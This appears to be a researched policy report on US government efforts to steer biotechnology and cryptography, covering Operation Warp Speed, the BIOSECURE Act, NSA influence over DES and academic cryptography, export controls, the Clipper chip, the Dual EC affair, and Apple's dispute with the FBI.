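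Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, was much larger. The health department supplied most of the money and scientific direction, while the Defense Department handled much of the contracting and logistics. Several contracts were flexible agreements that avoid the usual procurement rules. The government paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were under way, so taxpayers would bear the loss if a vaccine failed. By August it had promised nearly $11 billion for six vaccines.

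| Company | Federal commitment by August 2020 | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | $2.5 billion for development and 100 million doses | Authorised December 2020 |
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | Authorised December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion for development and 100 million doses | Authorised February 2021, later withdrawn |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for development and 100 million doses | Authorised July 2022 |
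| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion for development and 300 million doses | Never authorised |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion for development and 100 million doses | Never authorised |

The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the programme began. New vaccines had usually taken years. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a dose by then.

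The government deserves only part of the credit for this. Pfizer finished first without federal development money, although the German government helped its partner, BioNTech. Washington guaranteed Pfizer a sale, using the same approach as BioShield but with a much larger budget and a product that was suddenly in wide demand. Moderna depended far more on public support.

That support was also easy to withdraw. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary.

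### Biotechnology as a contest with China

By then many in Congress were more worried about Chinese companies than about terrorists. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, warned that China was close to overtaking the United States. It recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years and setting up a White House office to coordinate policy.

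Cutting ties with China would be difficult. The commission estimated that American firms would need at least eight years to replace one Chinese company, WuXi AppTec, which develops and manufactures drugs for other firms. In a 2024 industry survey cited in Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), 79 percent of 124 biopharmaceutical companies had at least one contract or product with a China-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer.

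The BIOSECURE Act uses federal purchasing rules to reduce this dependence. Earlier versions named five Chinese companies, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The bill failed in the previous Congress partly because of doubts about whether those companies would get a fair hearing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025). The version that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence bill, names none and requires the White House budget office to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern". Federal agencies will be barred from buying from a listed company, or hiring a contractor that uses its equipment or services for the federal work. Similar limits will apply to grants. The defence bill also made biotechnology a national security priority for the Pentagon and offered American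 companies new opportunities there, according to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025).

A company can get onto the list in two ways. One starts with the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies". In the other, the budget office itself finds that the company acts for a hostile government and threatens national security.

WuXi AppTec has already challenged the first route. The Pentagon added the company to the military list on 8 June 2026, citing indirect state ownership and links to the Chinese army. WuXi AppTec sued, and a federal judge blocked the listing on 7 August. The government had misread a 5.32 percent figure as a state-linked fund's stake in the company, when the real stake was about 0.001 percent, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026). The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from the list in November but can list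 it again with better evidence, and the budget office can still use the other route.

None of the Act's prohibitions was in force in late November 2026. The budget office's first list was due by 18 December, and agencies then had to write guidance and change the procurement rules. Legal 500 expects the bans to begin in the second half of 2028 if every step takes its full time, with existing contracts protected until about 2033. The judge found that some clients had already cancelled contracts with WuXi AppTec and moved work to competitors within weeks of the June listing, although the company still raised its sales forecast for the year.

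On 22 October 2026 the Treasury also proposed a rule that would ban certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it as a step towards making American medicines at home (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). But according to Liu's *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (2026), the proposal leaves out deals in which large drug companies license medicines from Chinese firms. Such deals, counting buyers from all countries, were worth about $136 billion in 2025. A separate bill in Congress would subject them to security screening.

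## How did the National Security Agency lose its hold on cryptographic research?

Security agencies came to biology decades after the scientists, but in cryptography they were there first. Until the 1970s the NSA employed most of the Americans who understood the subject and kept their best work secret. It lost this near-monopoly in about ten years because banks and computer companies began to need encryption, academics began to invent methods of it without using government secrets, and the agency had little legal power over people who had never promised to keep quiet.

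### A standard for banks and government offices

Encryption scrambles a message using a fixed procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called the key. Outsiders who know the algorithm still need the key to read the message. They can try every possible key, so a longer key is harder to find. A key of three bits (binary digits) has eight possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion.

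In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty (Coppersmith, 1994, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*).

The government also wanted to protect its unclassified data. In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked the public for suitable encryption algorithms. OTA, the office that then advised Congress on technology, records that the bureau received few replies, none of them usable, and asked again in August 1974. This time IBM submitted an algorithm based on its earlier work, which included Lucifer, a cipher with a 128-bit key. After some changes, IBM's algorithm became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

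DES splits each 64-bit block of a message in half and scrambles the halves over 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into one half and looks up the result in eight fixed tables, each replacing six bits with four. Running the rounds in reverse with the same key recovers the message.

The NSA had advised IBM on the design, and outsiders were suspicious because the key was much shorter than Lucifer's and IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables. Critics, including Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie at Stanford, thought the agency might have weakened the algorithm or hidden a "trap door" in it. Some estimated that anyone with about $9 million could break the algorithm. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) investigated and cleared the NSA, but few critics were satisfied.

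### Strong tables and a short key

The critics were wrong about the tables. Coppersmith, who had helped design them at IBM, disclosed in 1994 that his team had known since 1974 about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine mixes the same key into both messages, so the key does not affect the difference that reaches the tables. If a table usually turns a given input difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can follow the pattern through the rounds and work back to the key.

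IBM therefore chose tables in which no input difference leads to any one output difference more than a quarter of the time. An attacker has to be right at table after table, so the odds shrink quickly. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. They found that using it to break DES would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's machine.

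According to Coppersmith, IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. He had an interest in defending his own design, but Biham and Shamir's results support him, since random tables would have been far weaker against the attack. Leung therefore cannot be right to treat the changes to the tables as part of the weakening of DES. It is less clear who deserves the credit, since Coppersmith describes the tables as IBM's work, while the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) attributes some of the improvement to the NSA.

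The critics were right about the key. An internal NSA history declassified in 2009 records that the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56 (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Trying every possible key therefore took 1/256 of the work that a 64-bit key would have required, but 256 times the work of a 48-bit key.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency aimed to protect companies and individuals against "anyone other than a country with a dedicated effort and capability". That would explain both decisions. Good tables blocked shortcuts that a talented outsider might find, while a short key left DES open to an attacker who tried every possible key, which only a government could then afford to do. But in 1979 Inman had publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken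 it, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own history. By 1998 computers were cheap enough that a civil liberties group broke DES with a machine costing less than $250,000.

DES also helped create the experts whom the NSA would soon try to restrain. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* repeats the judgement that DES did more than anything else to stimulate the study of code-breaking, because it finally gave outsiders a serious algorithm to analyse.

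### A secret agreed in public

With DES, both sides need the same key before they can talk. An army can send keys by courier, but a shop cannot do that for every new customer. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a solution in "New Directions in Cryptography", a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret number even while an eavesdropper listens to everything they say.

For example, Anna and Ben openly agree on two numbers, a modulus of 23 and a base of 5. Each also picks a secret number. They then raise numbers to a power, divide the results by 23 and keep only the remainders.

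| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a secret number | 6 | 15 |
| Raises 5 to that power | 5⁶ = 15,625 | 5¹⁵ = 30,517,578,125 |
| Divides by 23 and sends the remainder | 8 | 19 |
| Raises the number received to her or his own secret power | 19⁶ = 47,045,881 | 8¹⁵ = 35,184,372,088,832 |
| Divides by 23 and keeps the remainder | 2 | 2 |

Both get 2, because each has in effect raised 5 to the power of 6 × 15. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but neither of the secret numbers. With numbers this small, she can find Anna's by trying successive powers of 5, and will succeed on the sixth try. If the modulus has several hundred digits, Anna and Ben's calculations still take a computer only a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the secret numbers on an ordinary computer. Anna and Ben can then use the shared number as the key for a conventional cipher such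 as DES.

Diffie and Hellman also described a system in which each person has a public key, which anyone can use to send them a message, and a matching private key, which they use to read it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a way to build one, now called RSA after their initials. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. *Scientific American* described it that August, and about 7,000 readers wrote to ask for the full report.

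Each of those readers could use the method. A country that wants to build a bomber or a moon rocket needs factories and years of practice, even if it has the drawings. Anna and Ben's exchange needs only a computer and a few lines of instructions, and because people can copy, post or memorise those lines, the government can't withdraw them once a journal has printed them.

Even perfect secrecy at Stanford would not have kept public-key cryptography from others for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had discovered its main principles between 1970 and 1974. The British government kept their work secret until 1997, which deprived them of the credit but hardly delayed anyone else.

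### A letter and two secrecy orders

According to the internal history, the NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified. But the two men had worked it out without access to any secrets, so they broke no promise by publishing it.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work and was organising a conference at Cornell University that October. Meyer pointed out that encryption was on the Munitions List. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking arms-export law, on the theory that publishing a technique amounts to exporting it. He gave only his home address, but *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. But people inside the agency had been discussing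 the same legal argument.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz thought that publication was legal and that a prosecution might fail because the First Amendment protects free speech. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court, but that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers. On Schwartz's advice, Hellman presented the papers while the students stood on the stage. The government took no action.

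The NSA had a stronger tool in the Invention Secrecy Act, a 1951 law on secret patents that also covers private inventors. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two cases. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that one of its professors, George Davida, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It did not say why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler, received a similar order.

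Both cases reached the newspapers, and Davida's chancellor denounced the NSA. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. The orders were legal, but they relied on the inventors keeping quiet about them. They also applied only to people who sought a patent, so a professor who published without seeking one would never receive an order.

The NSA had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, wrote it down. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined that law alongside invention secrecy and public cryptography. Inman had his lawyers draft a similar bill for cryptography, which would have created a board that could restrict sensitive information for up to five years, with prison terms for violators.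 The bill made no progress because Congress and the Carter administration were both trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over technology.

### Who pays the mathematicians?

Grants had given the government influence over genetic engineering and might have given it more over cryptography, but most of the academics' money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that supports basic research. In 1975 an NSF grantee asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for thinking so. Two years later the foundation agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment, but it would not accept advice to reject one unless the NSA gave reasons.

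The NSA approved the grant that led to RSA. According to the agency's internal history, Rivest's proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would harm national security, and offered to have the NSA fund the work instead. Adleman protested because he feared the government would end up classifying his research. The foundation funded him that December, on condition that he let it check any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation agreed on new wording.

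The foundation thus accepted a short delay but kept control of its own grants. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA had more influence over military funding, because Inman persuaded the Office of Naval Research, which had helped to pay for RSA, to consult the agency on future grants. The NSA also started a small unclassified grant programme, and Hellman was one of the first to apply. But because the main civilian funder did not share the NSA's priorities, grants gave the agency little leverage over most academics.

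### Inman's case and Hellman's

Inman made his case in January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned of "a very real and critical danger" that open discussion of cryptography would damage the government's ability to gather intelligence from foreign communications, and he implied that the NSA did break some codes. He wanted to settle the matter with researchers by discussion, but thought the government might sometimes have to restrict the most sensitive work.

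Wallerstein gives the agency's reasons in more detail. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. Publications might also expose flaws in American codes. The armed forces could not easily replace these codes, because some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

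Hellman accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but thought that computers had changed the problem. In a memo to Schwartz he wrote that companies now needed encryption, that automated records made mass surveillance possible, and that weak commercial codes themselves threatened national security. A 1981 report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made much the same argument. Diffie, whom the NSA put in its hall of honour in 2020, had more personal reasons. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, quotes him as caring about "an individual's privacy as opposed to government secrecy".

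Inman's argument was weak in practice because outsiders could not check it. Hellman had asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they would not tell him, presumably because the list would have revealed what the agency could and could not break. Researchers had to trust the NSA about the danger, soon after congressional inquiries had exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies.

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign targets had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so the harm was smaller than he had feared. He also said that if he could make the decision again, he would want good commercial encryption available quickly, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. Hellman later admitted that at the height of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right.

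### Review by consent

After his bill failed, Inman turned to voluntary restraint. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980 with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of every paper on cryptography but rejected it, partly because none of them had seen enough to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

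Instead, in 1981 they proposed letting authors send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the outcome. Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, also a member, voted against it because he thought a voluntary system might become compulsory.

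By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It saw a security problem in only two of them and resolved both with the authors. It also helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, which a voluntary system could not rule out.

The most serious test came in the late 1980s, when Merkle, who had moved to Xerox, wrote a paper on faster ways to encrypt data. The NSA wanted it suppressed. Leung recounts that Xerox agreed, but one of the paper's reviewers objected and put a copy on the internet. The NSA then withdrew its request. Persuading an author's employer was no longer enough to suppress a paper, because anyone with a copy could send it around the world.

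The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the scheme was still in effect and seemed to have done academic research no lasting harm, but Inman remembered it falling apart after about ten years because encryption had acquired so many uses. Perhaps it remained formally in effect after most authors had stopped using it. Davida had feared that the review would become compulsory. It never did, perhaps partly because the NSA so rarely asked for changes.

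### Who sets civilian standards?

By the mid-1980s the NSA had a better chance of influencing which algorithms people used than which papers researchers published. Authority over civilian encryption had been in dispute since late 1977, when President Carter gave the Commerce Department a share of it. In September 1984 President Reagan shifted authority back toward the NSA with a directive known as NSDD-145. It put the agency's director in charge of approving security standards for government computer systems, including those holding sensitive but unclassified information. Leung quotes a later internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

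The NSA also announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988. It had certified more than 400 of them by 1986, but argued that DES was so widely used that a hostile intelligence service would be tempted to mount a large attack on it. The agency offered tamper-proof chips containing secret algorithms instead. Banks had spent heavily on DES equipment and did not want to replace it, especially with something they could not inspect. Many companies suspected that the NSA would be able to read whatever the chips encrypted.

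Congress settled the question of authority in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems and left classified systems to the NSA. As part of the Commerce Department, NIST had more reason than the NSA to listen to banks and software companies. It renewed DES in 1988 over the NSA's objections.

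The division was less clear in practice, because most of the government's cryptographers still worked at the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum in which NIST agreed to use NSA guidelines where appropriate and to make its standards consistent with those for classified data. They also set up a joint working group. OTA later concluded that talks under this memorandum could delay, change or stop a proposed civilian standard without public notice, though officials at both agencies disagreed. The NSA also continued to advise on which encryption products American companies could sell abroad.

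## How far did controls on commercial encryption work?

By 1991 the NSA could no longer keep American academics from publishing on cryptography, but it could still keep American companies from selling encryption abroad. Until the 1970s almost no one but soldiers, diplomats and spies used advanced ciphers, which is why the Munitions List included encryption. Twenty years later the list also covered programs that office workers used to protect their email. The government still shared Inman's worry that foreign targets would adopt them.

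Exporters of strong encryption generally needed a separate licence for every sale, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Leung adds that the reasons for refusals were often classified and that companies could not appeal. A firm might therefore develop a product before learning that it could not export it.

### Forty bits

Under a July 1992 agreement between the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, companies could get quick approval to export products that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a key no longer than 40 bits. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the old rules had blocked exports even of antivirus software, and that the association expected encryption software to bring in more than $5 billion a year within five years. No law limited what companies sold inside the United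 States, but many did not want to maintain two versions of a product and sold the weak one everywhere.

The table shows what the limit meant, for a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Average time to find the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
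| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years | 60 billion billion years |

No civilian had such a machine in 1992, but ordinary computers could also break a 40-bit key, given enough time. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations. The message he decrypted came from the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser.

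DES, with its 56-bit key, was harder to break, and US officials claimed that doing so would take months and a network of computers worth millions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, set out to prove them wrong. It spent less than $250,000 and built a machine in less than a year that tested more than 88 billion keys a second. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, since at that rate it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Six months later it won another contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes with help from nearly 100,000 personal computers, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. EFF published the complete design only on paper because putting it on the internet might have been a crime.

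### A spare key for the government

Short keys helped the NSA read messages abroad but did little for the FBI at home, where criminals could legally use encryption of any strength. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to solve this with key escrow, in which the government would keep copies of the keys. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the Clipper chip, a microchip that manufacturers could build into telephones.

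Each chip had its own secret key. The government would split this key into two parts and give them to separate agencies, which EPIC, a privacy group, identifies as NIST and the Treasury Department. When two people made a secure call, their chips scrambled it with a fresh key. The chips also sent a copy of that key with the call, locked so that only someone with the chip's own key could open it. Police with a court order could get both parts from the agencies, combine them and listen to the call.

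The administration called the plan voluntary but put some pressure on companies to join. The chip used an NSA algorithm much stronger than anything companies could freely export, and the State Department promised to relax its export rules for products containing the chip. Companies would have had one convenient way to sell strong encryption abroad, and the US government would have held the decryption keys.

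Hardly anyone outside the government liked the escrow proposal. According to Leung, all but two of the 320 public comments were negative, and nearly 50,000 people signed a petition against it. Even the Department of Energy objected. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Civil liberties groups feared that escrow would become compulsory, and FBI files released in 1995 showed that the bureau did want to move in that direction.

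In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, which was selling the Clipper telephones, showed that users could defeat the escrow and still use the NSA's strong encryption algorithm. A careful criminal could therefore have denied the police access. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000.

In 1996 Vice President Al Gore tried again with "key recovery", in which private companies would hold the keys. The next year a group of leading cryptographers warned that such a system would be expensive and hard to secure, partly because thieves would want the stored keys too. Few companies took up the plan. Businesses had a use for spare keys to their own files, in case an employee left or forgot a password, but not for spare keys to telephone calls, which nobody needs to unscramble once they are over.

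### The programmer and the professor

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He released it because he expected the government to tighten its controls. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and volunteers in cities including Amsterdam and Auckland helped write the next version. In 1993 federal prosecutors began to investigate whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether the export was illegal.

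By then PGP's supporters had found a way around the rules, which did not cover printed books. MIT Press published the program's source code in 1995. Two years later European volunteers scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he noticed that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. He thought this absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle, less than four pages long, to show how a hash function could be made into a cipher. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish the program, or even his paper about it. He also had to register as an arms dealer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Voids Encryption Export Ban*. He sued in February 1995, and that June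 the department conceded that the paper was not restricted.

Bernstein's case concerned source code, the text that programmers write and other programmers can read. Before a computer can run it, another program has to translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. Bernstein argued that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was therefore a "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine.

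The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her. They objected as much to the licensing procedure as to the principle. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The president had no deadline for deciding applications referred to him, and no court could review the final decision. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech and gave no opinion on object code, the form in which companies sold most of their products. The third judge thought most people who exported source code wanted a working tool and had no interest in discussing it.

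The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing "never happened" (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003) because the government loosened the rules first. The case went back to Judge Patel, who dismissed it in 2003. Government lawyers had repeatedly assured her that Bernstein was free to continue his work, so she did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein said he would be back if officials changed their minds. The case never reached the Supreme Court, although Leung writes that it did.

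A similar case produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

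The two cases settled less than campaigners often claim. Courts now generally accept that source code is a form of speech. But no appeals court decision still in force prevents the government from requiring a licence to export encryption software, and the Supreme Court has never considered the question.

### Why the limits ended

The government relaxed the controls in stages.

| Date | Main change |
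|---|---|
| December 1996 | Most encryption moves from the State Department to the Commerce Department; companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to add key recovery within two years |
| September 1998 | The administration announces that 56-bit products no longer need key recovery, and that companies may send stronger ones to their foreign subsidiaries |
| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review; anyone may publish source code online after notifying the government |

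Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw the last of these changes as a victory. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that the old rules had hurt.

Software companies had lobbied hard throughout the decade, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why they won when they did. They lost the first time. In November 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to free most ordinary encryption software from the controls, but she dropped it after Gore wrote to her promising a new escrow proposal. By the late 1990s people had started to shop and bank online, and many more businesses needed encryption that foreign customers could trust. In 1999 more than half the House sponsored a bill to end most of the controls.

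Foreign competition strengthened the case for looser controls. The software association counted 210 foreign encryption products in the early 1990s, against 288 American ones. Another count found 281 foreign products that used DES by the end of 1997. Both counts came from organisations that wanted looser rules, and neither measured the products' quality. But the National Research Council, which had less to gain, also concluded that the controls were harming American companies. Tech Monitor reported that the council's committee wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit products easily and the government to raise that limit as computers improved.

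The courts mattered less. After the May 1999 ruling for Bernstein, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that, if the decision stood, the government would have to rethink its whole approach. The administration announced the last and largest relaxation that September, so the ruling may have sped it up. But the judges had considered only source code, and the companies mainly wanted to sell finished products. The ruling probably helps explain why the new rules were so generous to people publishing source code, but not why the government freed retail software.

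The government also gave up less than it seemed to when it freed 56-bit products for export in September 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken 56-bit encryption two months earlier, and the NSA could presumably break it much faster.

Diffie and Landau found in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the attacks of 2001 did not bring the old controls back. Companies still have to report certain products to the Commerce Department, though, and they need a licence to sell to countries under sanctions.

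### Control by quieter means

The government had other ways to access communications, some older than the export dispute. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments over the years. Many customers chose it because Switzerland was neutral. The two agencies had the machines rigged so that their code-breakers could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept the company until 2018, and journalists revealed the full story in 2020.

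Inside the United States, the FBI got much of what it wanted from Congress. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of October 1994 requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. In 2005 regulators extended it to broadband and many internet telephone services. But a company has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has the key, so the law did not settle the argument over encryption.

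The NSA also continued to influence NIST's standards. In the early 1990s NIST wanted to use RSA, the best-known public-key method, as the federal standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Leung recounts that the NSA objected and that NIST chose an NSA algorithm instead, despite complaints from most of the more than 100 organisations and individuals who commented. The NSA may have preferred its own algorithm partly because it was designed only to sign messages, whereas RSA can also hide their contents.

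A later dispute involved a hidden weakness. Encryption programs need random numbers to make their keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however long they are. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual EC, which relied on two fixed values that the NSA had supplied. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the values could have known a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the output.

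In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had done something like this on purpose. Their source was Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had given journalists thousands of secret documents. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC and later removed it from the standard. (Leung places the weakness in another NIST standard, the hash function SHA-3, which is a mistake.)

Snowden's documents also described a larger programme, Bullrun, to defeat the encryption that protects websites and internet calls. The NSA hacked into computers, worked with foreign intelligence agencies and persuaded companies to cooperate. A related project to influence the design of commercial products cost about $250 million a year. The agency sometimes avoided encryption altogether, for example by collecting data travelling between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's.

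A hidden weakness can also help people it was not meant for. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which made firewalls for companies and government offices, discovered that someone had tampered with its software. Juniper had used Dual EC with a value of its own, and outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced that value with another. With the new value, the intruders could probably have read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

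### Apple against the FBI

The disclosures gave American technology companies a commercial reason to be seen resisting their government. In September 2014 Apple announced that it would encrypt its phones by default, and Google soon promised the same for Android. That November WhatsApp began to introduce end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read the messages. James Comey, the FBI's director, warned that investigators were "going dark". He wanted companies to keep a way in for police, but in October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for a law requiring this.

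Two months later a married couple shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California, and police killed them the same day. The FBI had an iPhone used by the husband but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help. Apple refused because it would have had to write a version of its software without some of the phone's protections, which it argued would endanger all its customers. Later that month a judge in New York rejected a similar government request in a drugs case.

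The FBI withdrew its demand in March after paying someone else to get into the phone, so the case never settled whether a court can make a company weaken its own product. It showed that the police often have another way into a single device, but that this costs money and may stop working after the next software update.

Some other governments have gone further. Early in 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers. The American government took Apple's side. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though a narrower order reportedly followed.

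### What did the delay cost?

Export controls probably slowed the spread of encryption. Leung quotes the FBI as saying that they "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption products. Outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the United States gained from this, because the NSA does not publish what it reads. Encryption was also expensive and awkward for website owners to set up, which is partly why most web pages still travelled without it until about 2017, long after the limits had gone.

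The harms are easier to see, though hard to add up. Companies claimed to have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, but they had an incentive to give a high figure. The National Research Council also found that the rules had weakened products sold inside the United States, even though the law never required this.

The controls also caused harm fifteen years after they ended. They had limited exported products to 512-bit public keys, which was weak because public keys can be attacked by faster methods than trying every number and so have to be much longer than the other kind. Software makers had built in an "export" setting to comply, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick a modern browser and a website into using it. More than a quarter of secure websites, including some run by the American government, were open to one of these attacks,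 called FREAK. An attacker could break a 512-bit key with about $100 worth of rented computer time, then read or change what passed between the site and its visitors.

### Standards that anyone can attack

NIST had by then found a better way to choose a cipher. In 1997 it asked cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to DES and to try to break each other's entries. In 2000 it picked a Belgian design from 15 candidates and explained its choice. The design became the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA gave advice but did not supply the algorithm. NIST ran a similar contest for SHA-3 from 2007 to 2012. These open contests were a large part of why people still trusted NIST's standards after the Dual EC affair.

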